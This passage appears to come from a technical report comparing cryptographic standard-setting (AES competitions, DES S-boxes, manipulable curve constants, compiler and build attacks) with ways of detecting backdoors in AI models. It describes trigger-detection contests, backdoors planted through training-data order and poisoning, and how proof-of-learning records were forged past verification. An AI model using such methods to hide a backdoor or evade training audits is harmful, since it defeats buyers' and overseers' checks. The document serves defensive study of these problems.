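Bernstein's second complaint is that competitions reward speed at the expense of safety. Serpent's designers gave it 32 rounds, about twice as many as they thought necessary. One of them, Biham, estimated that Serpent needed 17 rounds and that Rijndael needed 8 of its 10. NIST described Serpent's security margin as high and Rijndael's as adequate, and its complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Later designers could conclude that a large security margin loses competitions. But people may not use a slow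 cipher at all. Until 2019, Android did not require phones to encrypt their storage if AES ran too slowly on them. In the 2023 paper, Bernstein suggests that NIST's preference for fast designs could explain the high failure rate of its selections, but he has not tested this.

His third complaint is about NIST's discretion in choosing designs. NIST's report on the first post-quantum round praised some designs partly for their "uniqueness and elegance" without defining either. According to Bernstein, NIST rejected 20 unbroken designs and never explained how it decided on 17 of them. Such discretion would help a saboteur with influence inside a selection body, because a decision is easy to steer when nobody has to justify it in detail.

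A scoring formula would not remove the problem, because someone has to choose the weights and submitters can design for a high score. Bernstein also relied on judgment when he organised CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that both hide a message and reveal tampering. Its committee of outside experts chose the winners, citing published analyses rather than publishing its own. CAESAR had two rules against sabotage. Submitters had to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in their design and state that they had hidden none. The statement could be false, but the analysis gave reviewers something to check. Anyone who lobbied committee members in private also risked disqualification.

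NIST argues that competitions focus the attention of cryptographers around the world on one problem, and its outside advisers urged it in 2014 to use them where appropriate. People outside the United States are also willing to trust the algorithms that competitions produce, whereas they never trusted Skipjack. But NIST acknowledges that competitions take years and demand a great deal of work from everyone involved, so it does not use them for most of its standards. According to Smid, NIST had to make the AES schedule long enough to gather evidence without risking the volunteers' interest.

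### Ranking AI models on unreleased tests

On 27 July NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests AI models and publishes the results. It began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organisations supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment.

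The test data stays unreleased because a model trained on it can score well by reproducing memorised answers. In a road map issued three days before the announcement, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks in four phases, but at launch it had results from only one model.

AITE should give buyers better evidence about ability than a developer's own test results. NIST did not design it to find hidden behaviour, and a ranking by ability would reveal very little about that. A model with a backdoor answers normally until the trigger appears, so its score stays the same. Suppose the trigger is one of the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A million test questions of 1,000 words each contain about a billion sequences, so if the words were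 random, the chance of the trigger appearing anywhere in the test would be about 1 in 125,000. Ordinary text is not random, but an attacker can choose words that rarely occur together.

A leaderboard could help an attacker. Buyers tend to choose models near the top, so a saboteur with enough money has a reason to make the subverted model very good. The AES competition would have had the same weakness if NIST had only measured the candidates' speed and run statistical tests on their output. NIST did both, but other people were already trying to break the designs by then.

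### Contests to find planted triggers

Researchers have held contests in which participants attack AI models instead of ranking them. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2023 with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, planted many triggers in language models. Each trigger made the model produce a particular harmful text. Contestants got the models' weights and the harmful texts, and had to work out the triggers. The organisers scored them on how often their answers produced the right text and how closely they matched the planted triggers.

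Contestants did very well on the first measure but badly on the second. Narek Maloyan and colleagues, who analysed the results in 2024, report that the best methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers. Guessing ordinary sentences of a similar kind scored about the same. Contestants could find many strings that forced the model to produce the text, but most of these exploited accidental weaknesses. Contestants also knew exactly what the hidden behaviour was, an advantage that buyers lack.

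A second contest took place in 2024 alongside SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Javier Rando and colleagues gave contestants five versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different secret phrase that switched off its safety training. Training had changed how each model represented the words in its own phrase, so the winning team narrowed the search by looking for words whose representations differed unusually between two versions. A buyer rarely has several closely related models to compare, and searching without them remains much harder.

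These results show a problem that AES reviewers did not have. Anyone could agree that a cipher was broken if an attack took less work than trying every key. Almost any language model will misbehave if someone searches long enough for the right input, so a contest that disqualified every model with such an input might have no winner. The organisers would have to decide in advance which behaviours count as failures and how much searching an attacker may do.

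### What a competition aimed at subversion would need

Submissions would have to remain unchanged. Each developer would submit one exact set of parameters, and the organiser would publish a short digital fingerprint of it so that a buyer could check that the delivered model was the one reviewers had examined. NIST's reason for refusing the CRYPTON change also applies here, because further training can alter a model throughout, and earlier findings may no longer hold.

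Open competitions are hard to fit to the pace of AI development. NIST took 45 months to get from its first AES announcement to its choice. A developer that replaces its main model every six months would release seven more in that time, leaving the winner badly out of date. A shorter contest would give reviewers less time than they had for Rainbow and SIKE. Competitions therefore suit models that a buyer plans to keep unchanged for years, perhaps inside an isolated government network, better than a chatbot updated every few weeks. A selection body could also run a permanent contest for detection methods, which may stay useful for longer than any one model.

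Reviewers would need the weights, the training data and code, and records of the random numbers used in training. Developers are unlikely to show these to their competitors, so the rivalry that drove the AES attacks would be mostly missing. Reviewers bound by confidentiality may also be unable to publish papers about what they see. The organiser would have to replace both motives with money, for example by paying teams for their time plus a large bonus for each backdoor they prove.

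Bonuses alone would not work well if most submissions are honest, because skilled teams could search for months and earn nothing. It would help if the organiser planted its own backdoors in some copies of the submitted models and mixed them with unaltered copies, so that reviewers always had something to find. The organiser would also learn what share of the planted backdoors reviewers caught and how often they accused an unaltered copy. AES had no such test, so when no one broke a finalist, nobody could say how likely the reviewers were to have noticed a weakness.

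Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, which depends on the number of planted backdoors:

| Planted backdoors, all of them found | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits apply only to backdoors like the planted ones. If the organiser plants simple trigger phrases and a saboteur uses a digital signature, the table can't be used to estimate the saboteur's chances. The organiser should hire separate teams to invent the planted backdoors and reward them for any that the reviewers miss. It would also have to limit how many models one developer can enter and check who is behind each entry, since every extra entry gives a saboteur another chance.

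## Constants whose origin can be checked

Rival designers can attack a cipher without knowing why its designer chose a fixed number in it. If the designer knows something about that number that the rivals don't, that number is a good place to hide a weakness. Cryptographers argued about this for years after the US government adopted DES in 1977.

### The DES S-boxes

DES contains eight tables called S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. They are the cipher's only nonlinear part, and without them an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. The government published the tables, but IBM and the NSA, which had advised it, would not explain how IBM had chosen the values.

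Critics alleged that the NSA had weakened the S-boxes to create a trapdoor for itself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. It also recorded that IBM had kept quiet because the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information. Richard George, the NSA official who later defended Dual EC, gave an account that is hard to reconcile with the committee's. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying "We had to change the S-boxes" to make them withstand attacks.

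The likely reason for the changes emerged when Biham and Shamir published a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages, where the two messages in every pair differ in the same bits. DES mixes in the key with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Since (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, the key cancels out of the difference, and the attacker can follow differences through the cipher without knowing the key.

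S-boxes make this harder because one input difference can lead to several output differences, but some are more likely than others. For the input difference 110100, the first S-box gives the output difference 0010 in 8 of 32 pairs, compared with 2 if the spread were even. The attacker chains likely differences across many rounds and can learn about the key from a pair that ends with the predicted difference.

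Against the full cipher, the 1990 attack needed about 2⁵⁸ steps, more than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. But Biham and Shamir found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break. Even reordering the eight original S-boxes in a particular way cut the work to about 2⁴⁶ steps. Someone had evidently chosen the S-boxes and their order to resist an attack that nobody had yet published.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, writing that the team knew of the attack by 1974. One of the team's rules was that no output difference could occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Each S-box that a chain of differences passes through therefore multiplies the chain's probability by at most a quarter, so a chain through 19 S-boxes would succeed at most once in 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) tries. After discussions with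 the NSA, the team kept its rules secret because they would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith had a reason to defend the team's work, but anyone can check the tables against the rules.

For more than a decade, outsiders knew only that the NSA had been involved in DES and that nobody would explain its tables. They would have known the same if the NSA had weakened the tables. The agency also refused to explain the constant Q in Dual EC, where the suspicion of sabotage was probably right. Outsiders can't tell an unexplained choice that strengthens a design from sabotage until someone discovers what the choice does.

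### Numbers with nothing up their sleeve

A nothing-up-my-sleeve constant is a fixed number taken from a source that the designer could not have influenced, such as the digits of pi. The name comes from magicians who show the audience an empty sleeve. Aumasson's *Backdoors up my Sleeve* compares two NSA designs. The first, SHA-1, is a hash function, a method for turning any data into a short, scrambled fingerprint. Four of its constants are the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, multiplied by 2³⁰. The second, the elliptic curve P-256, uses a coefficient calculated from the number c49d3608 86e70493 6a6678e1 139d26b7 819f7e90, and the NSA has not explained where that number came from. SHA-1's constants look more trustworthy, although one could still ask why the designers used the square root of 10 rather than 7.

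This approach suits constants for which almost any irregular value would work. It would have been a mistake for the DES S-boxes, because tables filled from the digits of pi would probably have been as weak as random ones. When a constant needs special properties, the designer has to publish the rules for choosing it and show that the constant follows from them.

### How many honest-looking procedures are there?

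Elliptic curves are a good test case because most of them fail the public security tests, so a designer has to search for one that passes. Suppose a saboteur knows a secret attack that works on a fraction ε of the curves that pass. A single procedure, followed honestly, produces a weak curve with probability ε. But if the saboteur can choose among *N* procedures that all look reasonable, the chance that at least one produces a weak curve is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, as *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) points out. This is about 63% when *N* = 1/ε and 95% when *N* = 3/ε.

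The same formula applies to an attacker who submits many weak designs to reviewers, but here the saboteur makes all the attempts in private. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and the public sees only one procedure and its result.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues carried out such a search in *How to manipulate curve standards*, first released in 2014. They had no secret attack, so as a harmless stand-in they called a curve "weak" if one of its coefficients, written in hexadecimal (base 16), contained the characters BADA55. They then tried to satisfy three increasingly suspicious audiences.

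The first audience only tests the finished curve. This is realistic, because government agencies in France and China have published curves with no explanation. The team started from a coefficient that repeated the string, counted upwards, and after 78 minutes on one processor core found a curve that passed every test.

The second audience wants the coefficient to be the hash of a published number, called a seed, as it is for P-256. Nobody can feasibly reverse a good hash function, so the saboteur can't pick a weak curve and then find its seed, but can keep trying seeds. The team wanted a coefficient that began with eight chosen characters. One seed in 2³² produces that, and only about one curve in 2¹⁵ also passes the security tests, so the search needed about 2⁴⁷ seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, each trying 170 million seeds a second, found a suitable seed within seven hours.

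The third audience also wants the seed to come from a natural constant by a systematic procedure. Here the saboteur has to vary the procedure, and the 2014 version of the paper lists the choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Natural constant or its reciprocal, and where to start reading digits | 73 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Length of the seed | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| Length of the counter that steps to the next seed | 5 |
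| Counter before or after the constant | 2 |
| Cut off the remaining digits or round them | 2 |
| How to get the second coefficient's seed from the first | 8 |
| All combinations | 1,401,600 |

Some combinations give the same result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), the revised version, puts the number tried at about 2²⁰, or just over a million. By chance, BADA55 should appear in the 128-character coefficient of about one curve in 136,000, so the team could expect about eight successes. The same search would have had a 65% chance of finding a curve with a real weakness that affects one curve in a million.

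The team published one success with the kind of explanation a standards committee might accept. They took the seed from the cosine of 1. Earlier designs had used pi, e and the sine of 1, so the cosine supposedly made the curve independent of them. They used the newest standard hash function at its highest security level. These choices all had sensible reasons, as did the choices in the million other procedures.

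Aumasson independently reached a similar number with a program that generates 1,990,656 sets of constants by combining 1,728 seeds, 8 ways of encoding them, 72 hashing methods and 2 ways of reading the result. Aumasson concedes that some of the choices are not very plausible, but rejecting half the options for one choice only halves the total.

### Measuring rigidity

It is therefore useful to ask how many other values a constant's designer could have justified. Rigidity is the degree to which a published procedure limits this freedom. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a page on a site by Bernstein and Lange, grades curves from "trivially manipulatable", where the designer can publish any coefficient, to "fully rigid". The counts in the 2015 paper allow a rough comparison. The last row assumes that the saboteur could try a billion seeds.

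| How the designer chose the curve | Example | Options | Chance of reaching a one-in-a-million weakness | Chance of reaching a one-in-a-billion weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest curve that meets the security rules | Curve25519 | Fewer than 960 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.0001% |
| Smallest numbers that meet the rules | "NUMS" curves of 2014 | 294,912 | 26% | 0.03% |
| Hash of a natural constant | Brainpool | About 2²⁰ | 65% | 0.1% |
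| Hash of an unexplained seed | NIST P-256 | A billion | Almost 100% | 63% |

The NSA offered its curves to an American banking-standards committee in the late 1990s. In response, the committee required hashed seeds and described the result as "verifiably at random". But a user can verify only that the coefficient came from the hash of the seed. In 1999, the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out that the NSA could have tried a million seeds or even a billion. He asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" after suggesting the digits of pi as a starting point instead.

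None of this is evidence that the NIST curves are weak. NIST said in 2014 that nobody knew of a sufficiently large class of weak curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made a similar argument in 2015. If the NSA could try only a billion seeds, it would need a weakness that affected about one curve in a billion. For P-256 that would be roughly 2²²⁶ curves, and Koblitz and Menezes doubted that outside researchers would have missed a family that large. This is only partly reassuring, because a researcher who examined random curves would still find a weak one only once in a billion.

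Brainpool, a German consortium, objected to the unexplained seeds and in 2005 published its own curves, derived from pi and e. Ten years later, Bernstein's team ran the published procedure and found that it did not produce any of the standard curves below 512 bits. A slightly different procedure, which Brainpool's members published in 2010, did produce them. The original procedure also hashed the same input twice, so a long run of digits appears in both coefficients of several curves. These look like honest mistakes, but the team could find no earlier mention of the mismatch. This suggests that hardly anyone had checked the curves, even though their main selling point was that they could be checked.

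Curve25519 left its designer the least room to choose constants. Its equation is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A prime so close to a power of two makes arithmetic fast, and 486662 is the smallest positive coefficient that meets the stated requirements. Two smaller candidates, 358990 and 464586, failed only a requirement that guards against what the designer called a "theoretical possibility". A reader could question that requirement, but it allows much less freedom than an unexplained seed.

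That designer was Bernstein, so he was assessing his own work. In *Second day NIST workshop notes*, a mailing-list exchange, a critic complained that nobody had counted the choices behind performance-based curves as carefully as those behind Brainpool's. The critic added that even a rough count suggested thousands. The figure of 960 in the 2015 paper is also an estimate. Still, with 5,000 options, the chance of finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million would be only about 0.5%.

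### The Russian S-box

Russia's standard hash function, Streebog, and its cipher Kuznyechik share an S-box, a table that rearranges the 256 possible bytes. The designers published the table without saying how they had made it. When cryptographers asked them at conferences, they usually answered that they had picked it at random from some set. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, by the French cryptographer Léo Perrin, reports that they also said they had lost the program that generated it. A memo to the ISO/IEC working group on ciphers likewise stated that the table came from a pseudo-random search in 2007 for one that resisted known attacks.

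Perrin showed in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019) that the table has a very regular structure. Under a kind of multiplication that cryptographers use on bytes, the 255 nonzero bytes split into 17 groups of 15. The S-box keeps 16 of these groups whole and sends them to groups related by a kind of addition. A random table would do this less than once in 2⁹⁰⁰ tries. The designers' answer could still be literally true if they picked from a set containing only tables with this structure, but then their answer left out the most important fact about that set.

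Perrin told an internet standards group in *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)* that he knew of no attack that used the structure, but he also couldn't think of a good reason to use it and keep it secret. The memo's main defence was that years of analysis had found no weakness in the table, but much of that analysis took place before outsiders knew about the structure. The IBM team had also kept quiet about the purpose of its tables, and its reason turned out to be good. The Russian designers may have had a good reason too, but unlike IBM's team, they gave an explanation that outsiders could test, and it was misleading at best.

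### Drawing the numbers in public

When almost any value would work for a constant, a designer can choose one at random. The designer first publishes the complete procedure, including the tests that a constant must pass, and names a future public event that will supply the seed. The event could be a national lottery draw or a release from NIST's randomness beacon, which publishes new random bits every minute. After the event, anyone can run the procedure and check the result. The French company CryptoExperts made an elliptic curve this way in 2016, using lottery draws from many countries.

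The procedure must be chosen before the seed is known, because a saboteur who knows the seed can search through a million ways of processing it, as Bernstein's team did with the cosine of 1. If the procedure comes first, the saboteur can't tell which one will give a weak curve, so the chance of a weak curve is ε however many procedures were available. Reviewers still need to read the procedure, because its tests could be written to favour weak curves.

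An attacker might also influence the draw. Someone who can secretly discard nine results and keep the tenth raises the chance of hitting a one-in-a-million weakness to about one in 100,000. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* warns NIST against hastily adopting a scheme based on Bitcoin, since a later study might show that attackers could have manipulated it. One defence is to combine several sources run by people who are unlikely to cooperate. In 2015, Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed another defence, putting all the contributions through a deliberately slow calculation so that the last contributor can't work out the effect of a contribution before the deadline.

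### Free choices in a training run

An AI developer makes many more choices than the designer of an elliptic curve. Some resemble SHA-1's constants because most values work about equally well, while others resemble the DES S-boxes because a random choice would make a bad model.

| Choice | Would a random choice work? | What a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the parameters | Yes, from a suitable range | A public seed |
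| Order of the training data | Usually | A public seed, with reasons for any planned sequence |
| Selection of the training data | No | Published rules and access for reviewers |
| Reward design (which answers later training favours) | No | Published rules and the reasons for them |
| Which saved version, or checkpoint, to deliver | Often not | A rule fixed before training |

Even the first two choices can matter. The backdoor in the random cosine units, which no efficient test can detect, enters entirely through the starting values. The order of the data can also change a model. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The data consist of two examples with value 1 and two with value 0.

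| Order | Parameter after each example | Final answer, if the cut-off is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 | No |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.75 | Yes |

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues turned this effect into an attack, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker changes only the order of the training data, without adding examples or changing labels. To plant a backdoor, the attacker works out how examples containing a trigger would shift the model's parameters, then looks for batches of ordinary examples that would shift them in nearly the same way. Feeding in those batches at the right moments teaches the model to respond to a trigger it has never seen. Other orders slowed training, and a single badly ordered pass through the data could undo what the model had already learned.

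An inspector who read every example would find nothing wrong, because the examples are clean. However, the experiments used standard image and text benchmarks, and the models were small compared with current ones. The attacker also needs a good estimate of the model's parameters during training, either from the model itself or from a similar one trained alongside it. The results don't show that the attack would work on a large language model, which sees much of its training text only once.

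### What a public seed would rule out

A developer could adapt the public draw to training as follows:

1. The developer fixes the data, the code, the reward design and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and publishes a hash of each. The hashes reveal almost nothing, but they would no longer match if the developer changed anything later.
2. A public draw at a time announced in advance supplies the seed.
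3. A standard generator turns the seed into the starting values and the order of the data.
4. After training, reviewers check that the files match the hashes and that the starting values and the order follow from the seed.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related way for a developer to commit verifiably to the random seed used in training.

Much of the protection comes from step 3 alone. In the attacks on the starting values and the data order, the attacker works backwards from the desired weakness to the "random" numbers. This corresponds to SafeCurves' lowest grade. A developer who has to derive these numbers from a seed with a sound generator can't work backwards and has to try one seed after another. Suppose a model has 100 cosine units, each with a one-in-ten chance of reacting to a given secret change in the way the backdoor requires. Only one seed in 10¹⁰⁰ would make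 all of them do so.

Drawing the seed publicly also protects against a developer who tries many seeds. Nobody could afford to do this with full training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, but fine-tuning is much cheaper. If a useful flaw appears by chance in 1 of every 100 fine-tuning runs, a developer who makes 300 private runs has a 95% chance of getting it at least once, compared with 1% for a single run with a public seed.

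Training runs rarely go exactly to plan. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 sudden jumps in the training error. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This was ordinary maintenance, but a developer who could choose between two ways of restarting on 20 occasions would have about a million possible runs to choose from. The commitment in step 1 would have to include a rule for restarts, perhaps with a fresh public draw for each one.

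These steps would not stop someone from poisoning the data. If 250 poisoned documents are in the collection when the developer publishes its hash, they will stay there, and the seed will only affect when the model is trained on them. The developer could also use the seed to select data, for example by training on a random half of a larger pool, but an attacker would then need only about 500 documents in the pool to get 250 into the training run. Choosing at random from all possible documents would avoid the developer's bias but produce a poor model, so someone has to decide what to include. For that decision, and for the reward design, a developer has to explain the rules, as IBM's team did in 1994. Reviewers could fully check the S-boxes against IBM's rules because each table has only 64 entries. They can also check that a data set follows the developer's rules, but a poisoned document may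 follow them too.

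## Independent implementations and independent retraining

An independent implementation is a version of a design built from its public specification by people who did not write the original. Reviewers who have a full specification can build one and compare its results with the original's. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to repeat its training, which costs far more and normally produces a different model.

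### What a second implementation can reveal

Two correct programs for the same cipher must produce identical output from the same key and message. Standards bodies make the comparison easy by publishing test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. In one test vector from the AES standard, the key is the sixteen bytes 00 to 0f in order, the message is 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff, and the encrypted result is 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a.

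Each test vector checks only the parts of the program it uses. Encrypting one block with a 128-bit key takes 200 lookups in AES's substitution table, which has 256 entries. A program with one wrong entry would therefore pass a random test about 46% of the time. With ten random keys and messages, its chance of passing every test falls to about 0.04%.

Faults that affect very few inputs are much harder to catch. In January 2015 the developers of OpenSSL fixed a squaring routine that gave a wrong answer for about one random input in 2⁶⁴ on one type of processor. A billion random comparisons a second for a year would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding it. A saboteur who planted such a fault would know which inputs trigger it. In 2008 Eli Biham, Yaniv Carmeli and Adi Shamir showed that if a processor multiplied one pair of numbers wrongly, someone who knew the pair could use it to recover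 secret keys.

An independent implementation could have exposed both the idle second generator and the replaced Q in Juniper's software, if Juniper had published its design and let testers set the seed. Either fault would have made ScreenOS's output differ from a correct program's. Juniper's self-test didn't help because the intruder had changed its expected answer, so test vectors need to come from someone other than the program's supplier.

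Comparing implementations on test vectors would have missed the Debian fault, because test vectors supply the seed and the fault was in how Debian's systems chose theirs. A comparison also can't reveal a flaw in the specification. Two correct implementations of Dual EC with the standard P and Q produce identical output from the same seed, and anyone who knows d can predict that output.

Programmers working independently can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

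### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Reviewers usually read a program's source code, but computers run a translation of it into machine instructions, called the binary. The program that translates is a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code:

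1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the binary and puts the original, clean source back.
4. Anyone who later recompiles the compiler from its clean source has to use the tampered binary to do it, and gets another tampered binary.

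Reviewers could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong. In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a detailed remedy, which he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, from an unrelated source. Call the suspect binary A and its published source S:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its machine instructions differ from A's because T generated them, but X should translate programs exactly as an honest A would.
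2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, the files match, because compilers that behave identically built both from the same source. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y lacks them and the files differ. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a major free compiler, using an Intel compiler as T.

The method works only if T does not contain the same attack. T can be slow, old or even have other backdoors, as long as it does nothing special when it compiles S. S must also compile to the same file every time. A match proves only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S.

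### Reproducible builds

Other software has a simpler version of the problem, since a company can publish clean source code and distribute a binary made from something else. If several people compile the published source and get the same file, they can compare it with the company's. Their files usually differ at first, because compiling tends to record the date, folder names and the order in which the computer listed its files. Developers who want reproducible builds remove these differences, for example by fixing the recorded date and sorting the list of files.

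This would have helped against the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose network-management software many US agencies used. Intruders swapped in malicious source code while the company's server was compiling updates. Anyone who had rebuilt the updates elsewhere from the proper source would have got a different file.

Reproducible builds depend on at least one honest person rebuilding the software with clean tools and reporting any mismatch. They also depend on trustworthy source code. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, hid a backdoor in the official source archive. Anyone rebuilding from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor and found no mismatch.

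### Why retraining gives a different model

Training resembles compiling, with the data and training code as the source and the parameters as the binary. But an outsider who repeats a training run from published data and code will almost certainly get different parameters, even when everyone is honest.

Some of the variation comes from random choices. A different seed changes the starting values and the data order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that even the same seed can give different random numbers on two makes of chip, because each has its own generator.

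Rounding causes the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting from the right, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each long sum among thousands of small processors, and the split depends on the type and number of GPUs. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

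In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same seed and software, and settings meant to remove randomness. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged. Newer, shorter number formats increase these differences. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) moved a model from two GPUs to four, and 18 times as many of its predicted words changed in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

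A finished model's answers can vary too. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), they can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on how many requests the GPUs process together, even when the model is set to pick the most likely word every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix by the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs but cut the number of requests the system could handle by about 61%. Other engineers later reduced that loss to about 34%. Without such a fix, a buyer whose answer from a hosted model differs from an evaluator's can't conclude that the provider has swapped the model.

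### What outsiders can rebuild

Fully open models give outsiders the materials they need to try retraining. *Apertus 1.5* provides saved versions of the model from several stages of training, so an outsider can repeat one stage without starting from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is similarly open about its Olmo models. The main obstacle is computing power. The costs below assume $2 per GPU-hour, only a rough guide because the chips differ.

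| Model | Reported training | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B, 1.6 billion parameters | 27.8 days on 48 GPUs | 32,000 | $64,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | 56 days on 1,024 GPUs | Up to 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Apertus (2025), 70 billion | About 3 months | Over 6 million | $12 million |

The Olmo figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025), and the Apertus figures come from *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the 2025 models, so retraining it from scratch would cost more. A large government could afford any of these runs, but few agencies would pay $12 million to check one purchase.

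They would also learn little about backdoors. The rebuilt model would probably get similar test scores with different parameters. If the original was trained on poisoned examples that were left out of the published data, the rebuilt model would lack the backdoor, but nobody would notice the difference until someone tried the trigger on both models. If the published data includes the poisoned examples, both models would probably have the backdoor.

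### Checking parts of a training run

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to verify the original run. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The developer saves the parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used for training in between. A verifier starts from one saved set of parameters, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting parameters W′ with the developer's saved parameters W. The verifier accepts W if the distance between the two is below a threshold δ, which has to be large enough to allow for the rounding differences that occur even when the developer is honest.

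That allowance also leaves room for forged records. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, produced records that passed verification without honest training. This was possible partly because the verifier saved effort by checking only the largest parameter changes, which let a forger influence which parts of the record it checked. Several of these researchers had also designed the original method.

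*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. The verifier subtracts the model's prediction error on each piece of text from its average error on text kept out of training. This score should jump at the first saved version after the model saw the text. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the record or skipped some of the data. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training, and the effect appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

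The test can't find undeclared data because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. Retraining a section can reveal a large addition, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect backdoors. That is a serious gap, given that Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor.

### Keeping the trainer and the auditor in step

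Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a threshold. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and regularly rounds to 32 bits, which usually erases the differences between GPUs. The exceptions are numbers nearly halfway between two rounded values. If the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns them into 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

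Both sides store a short hash of the parameters at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then keep halving the remaining stretch until they find the first interval where they disagree. With 1,000 saved hashes, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training in that interval to decide who is right.

The method gave exact matches for an image model with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned language model with 117 million. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor, who had to repeat the whole run. The image model's records take up 91 megabytes per step, so 100 passes through its data would need about 7 terabytes. A dishonest trainer could falsify some rounding choices, but Srivastava and colleagues found that an auditor needs only about 20 to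 25 of these choices per step, which gives the trainer little influence over the result.

### Random checks

Two systems from 2026 repeat only randomly chosen parts of a run. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for buyers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The system goes back to tolerating differences between runs, but compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step, instead of the parameters. It first measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, then rejects anything outside that range. It added 14.3% to the computing required and caught every attack in the tests, including one designed to stay within the permitted range that got past both proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting each. It does not aim to catch deviations too small to push the gradients out of range, and it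 assumes that most members of a checking committee are honest.

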